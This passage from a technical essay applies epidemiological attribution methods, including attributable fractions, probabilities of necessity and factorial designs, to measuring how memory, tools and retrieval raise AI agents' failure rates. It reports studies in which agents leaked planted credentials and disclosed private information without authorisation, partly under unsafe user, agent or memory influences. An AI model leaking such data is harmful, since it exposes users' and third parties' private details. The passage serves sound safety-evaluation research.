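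A further experiment used OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw, whose agents can read files and run commands. The researchers planted marked credentials in configuration files and gave the agents 20 routine developer jobs. An agent failed if a credential appeared in its reply, in a file it wrote or in the log of its tool calls. For each job, the memory held a note the agent had written about how to do the work. The researchers surrounded this note with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless material.

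Failure rates rose with the amount of material in all seven combinations of model and platform. The baseline already includes the note, so the increase measures the effect of the extra material, not memory as a whole. GPT-5.4's failure rate levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw and reached 0.30 on SecLaw, but on 20 probes that is 2 failures against 6, too few to establish a difference between the platforms.

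### Probes chosen because they had failed

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used two sets of probes for the office assistants. They drew one at random from harmless emails and the other from emails on which at least one memory design had produced a violation in a pilot run. Rates on the second set show how the designs behave under stress, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how often ordinary emails would lead to violations. The random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

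Choosing tasks by their past results can also distort a comparison if the tester reuses those results. Chen and colleagues picked 133 tasks that the agent without memory had failed in at least two of three runs, so its success rate on them was at most a third. When they ran it three more times on the same tasks, its success rate was 35.3%. Some of the original failures had been bad luck, and a tester who kept the old runs as the baseline would have credited memory with the improvement.

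### Failures that look memory-induced by chance

Suppose an agent fails 20% of the time with memory and 20% without it, and the two results are independent. Memory has no effect on the failure rate, but in 16% of pairs of runs (0.2 × 0.8), only the run with memory fails. A tester who counted only those pairs would report a memory-induced failure rate of 16%.

The correction is to subtract the reverse pairs, in which only the version without memory fails. They also make up 16%, and the difference is zero, as it should be. For memory in the office assistant, the general relation is

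v(MRT) − v(RT) = share failing only with memory − share failing only without it

If the two versions failed independently, 190 of the 1,000 tasks would fail only with memory and 40 only without it. Counting only the first group would give an effect of 19 percentage points. Subtracting the second group gives the correct figure of 15.

Pairs in which both versions fail don't affect this difference. Al-Tawaha and colleagues exclude them from the memory-induced count, which makes sense if memory changed nothing in those pairs. But the office assistant might leak a neighbour's telephone number without memory and the neighbour's bank details with it. Because both runs fail, the count leaves out memory's contribution to the worse leak.

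Assuming that the two versions fail independently overestimates how often they disagree by chance when some tasks nearly always fail and others almost never do. Even so, chance can account for all the differences between them. In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) ran a programming agent on 500 tasks, four times without memory and four times with each of four memory configurations. Depending on the configuration, a run with memory solved on average 17.3 to 20.4 tasks that a run without memory failed, and failed 15.3 to 21.4 that the run without memory solved. When two runs without memory were compared, each solved an average of 18.1 tasks that the other failed. A tester who counted only the tasks lost with memory would have attributed 15 to 21 failures per run to it, about as many as appear between two runs without memory.

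In other experiments, the reverse pairs are almost absent. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with and without retrieved memories that were accurate and relevant. Adding the memories lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%. Of the answers that were right without memory, 19.4% turned wrong. That alone would lower accuracy to 77.4%, so almost no wrong answers can have turned right. Chance failures at the original rate of 4% would have turned only about 4% of the right answers wrong. Memory therefore had a real effect in this test, but measuring how much of it came from the longer input would require a comparison with filler text of the same length.

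### How far tracing helps

Counting a failure against memory only when the unsafe content came from memory removes many cases where the two runs differed by chance. If the assistant reveals a fact that appeared only in the tenant's email, the leak doesn't count against memory, even if the run without memory happened to be safe. Xu and colleagues traced how their agent used each memory it received and found harmful use in only 1 of 87 losses.

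However, tracing depends on the judge's accuracy. A human annotator checked 855 of Al-Tawaha and colleagues' pairs and confirmed 81 of the 161 that the judge had marked as memory-induced. The judge also wrongly flagged 16.5% of the harmless responses with memory, compared with 4.5% of those without it.

| Labels | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20.2 points |
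| Human annotator | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11.0 points |

The judge's errors nearly doubled the apparent effect of memory but did not account for all of it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the errors also can't explain the upward trend, because they don't depend on how much the agent has stored. That is plausible for most of the errors, but in 26 cases the judge mistook a person's own data for someone else's, and a fuller memory is more likely to return such data. Comparing the judge's error rates for short and long histories would show whether the errors contribute to the trend.

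Tracing can also miss failures that memory caused. A difference of 11.0 points in 855 pairs is 94 pairs, so at least 94 must have failed only with memory. The annotator traced 81 to memory, leaving at least 13 untraced. Some of those may have failed by chance, but memory can also change an agent's behaviour without supplying the content of the failure, as the warning pages did in AgentREVEAL. In the experiment with planted credentials, the extra material contained no credentials, so a rule that required the leaked text to come from that material would have counted none of the increase.

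Tracing is most useful as a supplement to comparing failure rates. The difference in those rates, with the reverse pairs subtracted, estimates memory's average effect by any route, and the traced cases show how some of the failures happened.

### Removing each component in turn

The leave-one-out effect of a component is the full agent's failure rate minus its failure rate without that component. For memory in the office assistant, this is v(MRT) − v(RT), or 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. The margins below treat the two versions' failures as independent, because the rates alone do not show which tasks failed in both. Each margin is 1.96 times the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/1,000 over the two failure rates p.

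| Component removed | Failure rate without it | Leave-one-out effect | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5% | 15 points | ± 2.8 |
| Tools | 6% | 14 points | ± 2.9 |
| Retrieval | 14% | 6 points | ± 3.3 |

All three effects are clearly above zero. The effects of memory and tools are too close to rank, and retrieval's effect could be anywhere from about 3 to 9 points. Each figure estimates the effect of one change to the present assistant, such as how much safer it would be without memory but with the same tools and retrieval.

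The three effects are not separate shares of the assistant's risk, because they sum to 35 points and there are only 18 to explain. The excess of 17 points arises because removing components one at a time counts some failures more than once. Its margin of error is about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain it, and more runs would only measure it more precisely.

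## Turning a difference in failure rates into attributable risk

Removing memory from the office assistant lowers its failure rate from 20% to 5%. Epidemiologists have three standard ways to express such a comparison. If p₁ is the failure rate with the component on and p₀ the rate with it off, they are

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

relative risk = p₁ / p₀

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1 / relative risk

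| Component | p₁ | p₀ | Risk difference | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 20% | 5% | 15 points | 4.0 | 75% |
| Tools | 20% | 6% | 14 points | 3.3 | 70% |
| Retrieval | 20% | 14% | 6 points | 1.4 | 30% |

The risk difference is the leave-one-out effect. For memory, it is 150 leaks per 1,000 emails. The attributable fraction is the share of the full assistant's failures that would disappear without the component. Its full name is the attributable fraction among the exposed, because it covers only runs with the component on. With 1,000 emails per setting and independent failures, the 95% interval is about 66% to 81% for memory's fraction and about 15% to 43% for retrieval's.

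The attributable fraction also depends on what counts as one run. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu (2023) point out that smokers and non-smokers all die eventually, so comparing their lifetime risks of death would attribute no deaths to smoking. Similarly, the fraction shrinks when engineers score an agent over longer periods. If emails fail independently, the chance of at least one leak in 10 emails is 89% with memory and 40% without it, which gives an attributable fraction of 55%. Over 50 emails, both chances exceed 90% and the fraction falls to 8%, even though memory adds the same risk to each email.

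### When memory is on for only some tasks

Many agents use a component on only some of their tasks. The population attributable fraction is the share of all failures, in runs with and without the component, that would disappear if no run used it.

Suppose the office turns memory on for a random 400 of its 1,000 emails. About 80 of those leak (20%), and so do 30 of the other 600 (5%). Without memory, 5% of all 1,000 emails would leak, or 50, so memory accounts for 60 of the 110 leaks, or 55%. If memory were on for only one email in twenty, it would account for 13% of leaks.

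*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) gives two formulas for this fraction. RR is the relative risk, p is the share of runs with the component on, and q is the share of failures that occur in those runs.

Levin's formula: p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

Miettinen's formula: q(RR − 1) / RR

Here p is 0.4, q is 80/110 and RR is 4, so both formulas give 55%. They agree because the office chose the emails at random. Suppose instead that the office turns memory on only for long-running disputes, which are riskier even without memory. The invented rates below average to the same 20% and 5% over all 1,000 emails.

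| Type of email | Number | Failure rate with memory | Failure rate without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 400 | 35% | 11% |
| Routine | 600 | 10% | 1% |

The office would now see 140 leaks from disputes and 6 from routine emails. Without memory there would be 50 in total, so the true attributable fraction is 96/146, or 66%. An engineer with only the office's logs would compare 35% with 1%, get a relative risk of 35 and calculate 93% with Levin's formula. Correcting the relative risk to 35/11 and using the same formula gives 47%, which is also wrong. Miettinen's formula with the corrected relative risk gives 66%. Erren and Morfeld criticise estimates of work-related cancer for putting a corrected relative risk into Levin's formula, which is reliable only when there is no confounding.

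The engineers also have to decide what "on" means. One of the memory systems that Xu and colleagues tested adds a block of general working principles to every model call, so something relevant from memory reached the agent in 99.8% of runs. Leaving out items that appeared in at least a tenth of the tasks reduced this to 14.3%. Either definition could be reasonable, but the relative risk must use the same definition as the share of runs.

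### Fractions that do not sum to 100%

The three fractions for the office assistant sum to 175%, because a leak that needs both memory and tools counts towards both. A Canadian study of smoking, *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, gives the same explanation for heart disease. Researchers attribute a case to each of smoking, inactivity and poor diet if all three contributed, and doctors have several ways to prevent it.

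Lee and Wu discuss the 2017 Global Burden of Disease study, which estimated the fraction of oesophageal cancer deaths attributable to each of five risk factors: smoking (39.1%), alcohol (31.8%), a diet low in fruit (19.0%), high body mass index (18.6%) and chewing tobacco (7.3%). These fractions sum to 115.8%, even before counting any other cause.

Lee and Wu divide the deaths again so that the total is 100%. They first multiply together the shares that would remain after removing each factor:

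(1 − 0.391)(1 − 0.318)(1 − 0.190)(1 − 0.186)(1 − 0.073) = 25.4%

This is the share for all other causes. In the same way, Lee and Wu assign 41.9% to the five factors acting singly and 32.7% to combinations of them, but don't divide the 32.7% among the factors in each combination. The method assumes, among other things, that the factors multiply one another's effects and occur independently in the population. Lee and Wu acknowledge that all their assumptions are difficult to check.

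The engineers measured the bare model directly, so the office assistant's table can be used to check the method. Multiplying 0.25, 0.30 and 0.70 gives the bare model 5.25% of the full assistant's failures, but its measured share is 10% (2 points out of 20). The method would underestimate the bare model's share by almost half, even though the shares it assigns would still sum to 100%. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) instead divide the total among the risk factors by placing them in a sequence.

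A sum can also be too high because of how researchers calculated the fractions. Erren and Morfeld imagine a population in which 20% of people have an exposure that doubles their risk, 30% have another that triples it, and nobody has both. Removing only the first exposure would prevent 11.1% of cases, removing only the second would prevent 33.3%, and removing both would prevent 44.4%, the sum of the two. Erren and Morfeld use Levin's formula to get 16.7% and 37.5%, which total 54.2%. They conclude that attributable fractions may not add up even without synergy, where causes do more together than separately. But their total is too high because they misapply the formula, treating everyone without a given exposure as having the lowest risk, including people with the other exposure.

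The fractions can also sum to too little. If the assistant's notes and the company's documents contained the same bank details, removing only one of them might prevent no leaks. Both fractions would then be zero, even if removing both sources would prevent every leak.

### The probability that memory was necessary for one leak

The 75% figure for memory describes 200 failures as a group. A tenant whose bank details went to a plumber may want to know whether that leak would have happened without memory. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity (PN) as the probability that a failure would not have occurred without the component, given that the component was on and the failure did occur.

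Nobody can observe this directly, because one run cannot happen both with and without memory. But if the choice of which runs have memory is unrelated to their risk, the two failure rates set limits:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

For memory, the limits are 75% and 100%. At the lower limit, all 50 emails that leak without memory also leak with it, so memory is necessary for only 150 of the 200 leaks. At the upper limit, memory prevents those 50 leaks and causes 200 different ones. The same formula gives the range of 60% to 100% for Ann's aspirin.

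The upper limit on the probability of necessity is below 100% only when the two failure rates sum to more than 100%. If an agent fails on 80% of hard tasks with a component and 60% without it, the probability is between 25% and 50%.

The probability equals the lower limit if the component never prevents a failure, an assumption called monotonicity. Memory's attributable fraction is the probability that memory was necessary for a leak only if this assumption holds and there is no confounding. Tian and Pearl consider the name "attributable fraction" a misnomer because the calculation uses only failure rates, which cannot establish attribution without causal assumptions.

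Courts have often required an exposure to at least double the risk, because the lower limit on the probability of necessity is then at least 50%. With a relative risk of 1.4, retrieval would fail this test, but its probability of necessity could be anywhere from 30% to 100%. Failing the test therefore does not show that retrieval was probably unnecessary. Courts have also made exceptions. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which workplace asbestos had raised the risk of mesothelioma, a cancer, by only about 18%. The UK Supreme Court still held the workplace exposure fully responsible because it had "materially increased the risk".

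If the choice of runs is related to their risk, engineers can combine their logs with an experiment. Tian and Pearl show that the lower limit is then

(overall failure rate − failure rate with the component off everywhere) / share of all runs that had the component on and failed

In the disputes example, this is (14.6% − 5%) / 14%, or 69%. The estimate from the logs alone would have been (35% − 1%) / 35%, or 97%.

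### Dividing one cancer between smoking and asbestos

Neither the attributable fraction nor the probability of necessity divides responsibility between causes. Luo and colleagues propose a way to divide it between two causes and apply it to lung cancer data from Norway.

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

For a smoker who was exposed to asbestos and has lung cancer, the attributable fraction for smoking is (4.51 − 0.67)/4.51, or 85%, and for asbestos it is (4.51 − 0.95)/4.51, or 79%. The two fractions sum to 164%.

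Luo and colleagues make two assumptions to obtain shares that sum to 100%. The first is no confounding, meaning that the four groups differ in risk only because of their exposures. The second is monotonicity, which here means that neither smoking nor asbestos ever prevents lung cancer. Every patient with both exposures then belongs to one of five causal types, defined by the combinations of exposures under which that person would develop cancer.

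| Causal type | When cancer would occur | Share of patients | Responsibility of smoking | Responsibility of asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | Only with both exposures | 66.7–78.9% | 50% | 50% |
| Smoking-only | Whenever the person smokes | 6.2–18.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Asbestos-only | Whenever the person is exposed to asbestos | 0–12.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Parallel | With either exposure | 0–12.2% | 50% | 50% |
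| Doomed | Even with neither | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |

The shares of patients are mostly ranges because the data do not show whether smoking alone and asbestos alone would cause cancer in the same people. The last two columns show responsibility under Luo and colleagues' equal-split rule, which gives each exposure half if both played an active part and gives one exposure all of it if only that one did.

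Averaging these responsibilities over the types gives exact shares:

smoking: (4.51 + 0.95 − 0.67 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 51.77%

asbestos: (4.51 + 0.67 − 0.95 − 0.12) / (2 × 4.51) = 45.57%

The remaining 2.66% goes to background causes. Each cause's share is exact even though the mix of types is uncertain. Raising the parallel share by one point raises the synergistic share by one point and lowers the smoking-only and asbestos-only shares by one point each. Under the equal-split rule, smoking gains half a point from each increase and loses one point from the drop in the smoking-only share, so its total does not change. The same is true for asbestos. With two causes, this formula gives the same result as the Shapley value.

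Smoking was necessary for the cancers of the synergistic and smoking-only patients, who make up 85% of the total. Asbestos was necessary for the cancers of the synergistic and asbestos-only patients, who make up 79%. The two fractions sum to more than 100% because both include the synergistic patients. Given the two assumptions, the data establish these fractions, the ranges for the types and the share of patients who would have developed cancer anyway, but not that a synergistic cancer is half due to smoking and half due to asbestos.

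Luo and colleagues show how much the rule matters by trying others on the same data.

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| More weight on background causes | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| More weight on workplace exposure | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The same measurements give smoking the larger share under the equal split and asbestos the larger share under the workplace rule. The choice of rule matters less when one cause does most of its harm alone. Luo and colleagues also tried an invented version of the data in which asbestos alone carried a risk of 4.00% instead of 0.67%. Asbestos then had the largest share under all four rules they tested, including one designed to put more weight on smoking.

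The equal-split formula can also divide the office assistant's failures between memory and tools if retrieval stays on throughout. The failure rates are 3% with neither, 6% with memory, 5% with tools and 20% with both. Memory's share is (20 + 6 − 5 − 3)/40, or 45%, and tools' share is (20 + 5 − 6 − 3)/40, or 40%. The other 15% would occur with retrieval alone. These shares are smaller than the separate fractions of 75% and 70% because the formula splits the joint failures instead of counting them twice. The shares are valid only if neither memory nor tools ever prevents a leak.

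### Whether components also prevent failures

That assumption is doubtful for the office assistant. A note that a tenant's former partner must not learn her new address could prevent a leak, even if other notes cause many more. Adding any component to any combination in the assistant's table raises the failure rate, but a component can raise the average and still prevent some individual failures. Luo and colleagues consider monotonicity supported by a similar pattern in their data, where cancer is more common with each added exposure.

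In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) divided visual reasoning tasks into steps and gave 12 multimodal language models correct answers, wrong answers or no answers to the earlier steps. Wrong answers lowered accuracy on perception and spatial tasks for all 12 models, but raised it on cognitive tasks for 10 of them. The researchers therefore did not assume monotonicity, and they present their scores as lower bounds on the probabilities of causation.

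Memory can also help or harm. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, had a model answer questions with and without a stored web page. When they paired pages with questions at random, adding the page corrected 11.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 14.5% of the right ones. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain these changes, because repeated runs in the same session gave consistent results. The content of the pages may not explain them either, since moving a page within the prompt changed 10% of the results. Whether or not the content was responsible, monotonicity would be false, because adding the page both caused and prevented errors. The model answered in a single call, so the percentages may differ for an agent that takes many steps.

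The evidence from programming agents is less direct. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, chance could explain the tasks gained and lost with memory. However, their judge model also classified 714 cases in which the agent acted on something from memory. It rated the memory as helpful in 421 cases, harmful in 16, and without effect or unclear in the rest. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that memories from other kinds of tasks generally improved programming agents but sometimes misled them. One agent, for example, applied a routine for writing files in R to a C++ program, where it did not work.

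Randomness makes monotonicity even harder to satisfy. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study outcomes that remain random even when everything that influences them is fixed. For such outcomes, monotonicity requires that, in every situation, failure is either certain with the component or impossible without it. An email that leaks 20% of the time with memory and 5% without it breaks this rule, because the assistant will sometimes leak only when memory is off.

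Watson and Beckers propose a weaker assumption, stochastic monotonicity, under which the component never lowers the probability of failure in any situation. The lower limit on the probability of necessity is still the attributable fraction, AF. If the engineers assign the component at random, the upper limit becomes

AF + (1 − AF) × (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₁ + p₀)

This lowers the upper limit from 100% to 98.5% for memory, 97.9% for tools and 89.6% for retrieval. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but it adds little information here because the ranges remain wide.

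When failures are random, a component may also have a high probability of necessity even if it does no harm. Suppose every email has a 20% chance of leaking, with or without memory, so memory's attributable fraction is zero. After a leak with memory on, a new run without memory would succeed 80% of the time, which makes the probability of necessity 80% under Watson and Beckers' definition. But a new run with memory still on would succeed just as often.

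Engineers can look for violations of monotonicity by comparing failure rates within groups of similar emails. If memory reliably lowered the rate for emails from former partners, for example, both versions of the assumption would be false. Removing memory would still prevent a net 75% of the full assistant's leaks, and 75% would still be the lower limit on the probability of necessity. But there could be eight causal types instead of five, including some in which memory or tools prevent leaks, and the equal-split formula would be invalid.

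## Testing components in combination

If the engineers remove the office assistant's components one at a time, they count some leaks more than once, because those leaks need more than one component. To measure those leaks separately, they have to compare combinations of components, which they can do with their eight-row table.

### When both are needed, and when either is enough

Two hypothetical agents show how misleading testing components one at a time can be. Each agent has two components, A and B, and fails on 10% of tasks when both are on.

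| | Neither on | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure needs both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Either is enough | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first agent, removing either component prevents every failure, so A and B each look fully responsible. In the second, removing only one changes nothing, so neither looks responsible, even though removing both would prevent every failure. Adding each component alone to the bare agent produces the opposite mistakes, attributing zero points to each component in the first agent and 10 to each in the second. Neither method gives shares that add up to 10 points.

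A tester could assign A and B five points each because they behave identically, but that would be a decision about fairness, since the failure rates fit any other split equally well. Components also rarely behave identically. In the office assistant, adding memory and then tools to the bare model raises the failure rate by 2 points and then 10. Adding tools and then memory raises it by 1 point and then 11. Both sequences correctly describe the same four failure rates.

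*Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case close to "either is enough". The agent in the study translates theorems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics. It could use a compiler that returns error messages, a search tool that looks up names in Lean's library, and a smaller model that writes first drafts. Zhang and colleagues tested all eight combinations on 400 theorems. Search raised the share of faithful translations by 12.4 points when the compiler was off, but by only 1.2 points when it was on. The compiler and the search tool draw on the same library, so the error messages probably gave the agent much of what it would have searched for.

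A tester who removed only search from the full agent would have seen a loss of 1.75 points and might have judged search nearly useless. The compiler was the stronger substitute, giving 61.25% faithful translations alone, compared with 33% for search alone. Zhang and colleagues' setting with no tools was the base model's answer to a single prompt, so adding the first tool also added the agent's loop. Keeping the drafting model on in every setting avoids this problem, and search then adds 11.5 points without the compiler and 1.75 with it.

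Components can also interfere with each other. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) tested an agent that queries databases, giving it remembered facts, written reflections on earlier attempts, or both. The agent skipped the unnecessary step of listing the tables 77% of the time with facts alone but only 20% of the time with both, because the reflections contained a plan that began with that step and the agent followed it. Adding facts to reflections lowered the success rate from 58.8% to 52.9%, a difference of only three questions out of 51.

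Removing a harmful influence can increase risk. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 210 workplace tasks and varied three influences: the user, other agents, and the contents of the agent's memory. Each could encourage safe behaviour, encourage unsafe behaviour, or be neutral. Agents disclosed information without authorisation in 16.5% of cases when no influence was unsafe, 60.1% when two were, and 50.3% when all three were. Every pair of unsafe influences led to more disclosure than all three together.

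When all three influences were unsafe, making any one of them neutral would have increased disclosure by about 10 points on average. A leave-one-out test would therefore have made each influence look protective, although together they increased disclosure by 34 points. Five of the six models showed this pattern. Luo, Mao and colleagues suggest that a third unsafe influence may be redundant or conflict with the other two, but they did not test this explanation.

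### Factorial designs and interactions

A factorial design tests every combination of components switched on and off. Three components need 8 settings, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus their separate effects. For memory and tools with retrieval off, it is

v(MT) − v(M) − v(T) + v(∅) = 14 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 9 points

This is also the difference between what tools add with memory (10 points) and without it (1 point). The interaction among all three components is what remains after subtracting the separate effects and the pairs:

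v(MRT) − v(MR) − v(MT) − v(RT) + v(M) + v(R) + v(T) − v(∅) = 3 points

The full 18-point increase then divides as follows. The margins assume 1,000 independent tasks in each setting and would usually be narrower if every setting used the same emails.

| Term | Points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 2 | ± 1.5 |
| Retrieval alone | 1 | ± 1.4 |
| Tools alone | 1 | ± 1.4 |
| Memory and retrieval | 1 | ± 2.3 |
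| Memory and tools | 9 | ± 2.8 |
| Retrieval and tools | 1 | ± 2.2 |
| All three | 3 | ± 4.4 |

The last four terms divide the 14 points that arise only when components are combined. Removing memory removes every term that includes it, or 2 + 1 + 9 + 3 = 15 points. The three leave-one-out effects sum to 35 because they count each pair term twice and the three-way term three times.

Many factorial studies instead report main effects, which average a component's effect over all settings of the others. Zhang and colleagues report main effects for their tools. In the office assistant, the average failure rate is 11% across the four settings with memory and 3.25% across the four without it, so memory's main effect is 7.75 percentage points. The main effects of tools and retrieval are 6.75 and 2.75 points.

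These figures have a margin of only about 1.1 points, compared with 2.8 for memory's leave-one-out effect, because all 8,000 runs contribute to each of them. But they are averages over eight assistants, most of which the office would never use. They also sum to 17.25 points instead of 18, so they do not divide the 18 points into shares either.

Whether two components interact can depend on how the engineers compare failure rates. Memory doubles the bare model's 2% rate, and retrieval multiplies it by 1.5. If the engineers add the two increases to the bare rate, they predict 5% with both components, which is 1 point below the measured 6% and so indicates an interaction. If they multiply the effects instead, they predict 6% and find no interaction. For memory and tools, multiplying also predicts 6%, but the measured rate is 14%, so the engineers find an interaction with either method.

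### The cost of higher interactions

The engineers can be confident that memory and tools interact, but the three-way term could be from about −1 to 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-way term of 3 points, they would need about 4,400 tasks in each of the eight settings, or 35,000 runs. Detecting a memory–tools interaction of the same size would take about 7,200 runs, because it involves only four settings.

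A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only some of the combinations. The price is aliasing, which means that the chosen settings cannot distinguish certain effects from one another. Suppose the engineers tested only the assistants with memory alone, retrieval alone, tools alone and all three. Retrieval would appear to add 8 points:

(3 + 20)/2 − (4 + 3)/2 = 8

From the other four settings, it would appear to lower the failure rate by 2.5 points:

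(6 + 5)/2 − (2 + 14)/2 = −2.5

Retrieval's main effect in the full table is 2.75 points. An estimate from only half of the table combines this effect with the interaction between memory and tools, so it is too high in one half and too low in the other. Either estimate would be correct only if memory and tools did not interact, which is the assumption the engineers most need to test.

With more components, testing a well-chosen half of the combinations can work better. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of the 16 combinations of four components: retrieval, memory, a checking tool that the agent could call, and a compulsory final check. This design separates each component's main effect from the interactions between pairs, but it cannot separate those interactions from one another. For example, if retrieval and the final check helped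 only when used together, the results would look the same as if memory and the checking tool did. The main effects are also reliable only if three-way interactions are small. Retrieval had the largest main effect, lowering the average score by 0.037 on one set of tasks.

*Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026), a study of settings for training a small language model, tested half of the 32 combinations of five factors. This separates the two-way interactions from each other, but each is still aliased with a three-way interaction. The researchers therefore used this design only to find the important main effects and studied interactions in a follow-up with fewer factors. A health care trial described in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) took a similar approach to screen out ineffective features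 of feedback before testing the rest in practice. The 638 clinicians, managers and audit staff in the trial each received one of 32 versions of the feedback, half of the 64 possible.

Screening can discard components that matter only in combination. Some analyses assume "effect heredity". *The use of cross validation in the analysis of designed experiments* (2025) describes a weak form, which considers an interaction only if at least one of its components has a main effect. This assumption is often reasonable, but that depends on how testers measure the main effect. Tools alone add 1 point to the office assistant's failure rate, with a margin of 1.4. Engineers who tested each component on the bare model and dropped those without a clear effect would drop tools and miss the 9-point interaction.

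In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) studied a retrieval system whose eight stages could be combined in 30,720 ways. They planned 242 runs, enough to estimate the interactions between all 28 pairs of stages. But they dropped 63 runs of a method that had shown no benefit in a separate test, and another 12 failed because of time limits. That left 167 runs, too few to fit a model with 232 parameters.

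The researchers could still compare particular combinations with the sum of their parts. The three techniques that most improved retrieval separately would have raised its quality by 46.6% if their gains had added up, but the system that combined them improved it by only 17.2%. Across 17 combinations, the median shortfall was 41%. However, gains in how faithfully the answers followed the retrieved text nearly added up. Because the same system can show strong interactions on one measure and weak ones on another, an interaction in task performance is poor evidence of an interaction in risk.

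A developer who only wants to find the most important component may not need to test combinations. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents that Matter* that removing one agent at a time from a team identified bottlenecks as effectively as methods that test many combinations. The office assistant fits this result, since its leave-one-out effects and main effects both rank memory first, tools second and retrieval third. But a correct ranking does not show how much of the risk each component accounts for, and leave-one-out would miss both components in the case above where either is enough on its own.

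### All 32 combinations of five components

Liu's study avoids aliasing because it tested every combination of its five components, but it measured usefulness, not risk. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answered 100 questions that required facts from more than one article. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct answer.

Structured reasoning, an instruction to set out the evidence and what is missing at each step, had opposite effects in two agents.

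| Other components on | Score without structured reasoning | Score with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 0.284 | 0.217 | −0.067 |
| Tools, planning, memory and reflection | 0.142 | 0.210 | +0.068 |

A developer would keep structured reasoning after testing its removal from the full agent, but leave it out after testing its addition to tools. Adding reflection to tools also lowered the score, to 0.212, yet adding both reflection and structured reasoning gave 0.271. Liu calculated a three-way interaction of +0.175 among these three components, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.352.

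All these figures come from a single run of each setting. When Liu repeated 16 of the settings ten times, the loss from adding structured reasoning to tools shrank from 0.067 to 0.018, which could easily be chance (p = 0.364). Liu's published ten-run averages don't include the full agent without structured reasoning, so the gain of 0.068 still depends on one run. The interaction between structured reasoning and reflection, with tools on and the other components off, fell from 0.126 to 0.045. Removing memory from the full agent raised the score by 0.044 in the first run but lowered it by 0.007 on average over ten runs.

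The advantage of using only tools held up better over the ten runs. The tools-only agent averaged 0.233, compared with 0.177 for the full agent (p = 0.023), so some of the added components seem to harm this small model. Reflection is probably one of them, since adding it to tools lowered the average to 0.193 (p = 0.008).

### Whether the interactions are real

In Liu's experiment, the tool-use component included the command for submitting an answer. Every setting with tools scored at least 0.142, and none without them scored above 0.099. An agent that doesn't know how to submit an answer will score badly whatever other components it has, so planning or memory would seem to matter only when tools were on, even if the tools' search function didn't contribute. Liu acknowledges that the missing command partly explains the low scores. Giving the command to all 32 agents would have separated the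 ability to search from the ability to answer.

The same problem makes Liu's control for prompt length hard to interpret. Agents with two real components averaged 0.198, while agents with meaningless filler of the same length averaged 0.031. With four components, the scores were 0.177 and 0.024. Liu concludes that the content of the components causes the interference, not the length of the prompt. But Liu does not say whether the agents with filler kept the command for submitting answers, and they scored below the 0.047 of the bare model in the main experiment. Adding filler to an agent that kept its tools would be a better test. If its score fell as far as it does when real components are added, length could explain the loss.

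The interference also seems to depend on the base model. Liu tested eight settings with Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, and found scores between 0.395 and 0.398, too close to distinguish. The test was only a single run of 100 questions.

Liu's statistical analysis provides further evidence against large interactions. A model that gives each component one fixed effect and allows no interactions explains 91.6% of the variance in the 32 scores. Adding an interaction term for each of the ten pairs of components raises this only to 93.7% and lowers the variance explained in settings left out of the fit from 87.2% to 74.8%. Liu concludes that the effects are mostly additive and that developers can assess components independently.

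Most of the 91.6% comes from the gap between agents with and without tools, which accounts for about 86% of the variance by itself. The fixed effects of the other four components explain only about two fifths of the remaining variance, and the rest could be interaction or noise. Among the 16 agents with tools, scores in the single run had a standard deviation of 0.040, similar to the 0.027 to 0.049 for individual settings over ten runs. The model with pairwise interactions may therefore predict poorly only because 32 noisy scores are too few to estimate ten interactions.

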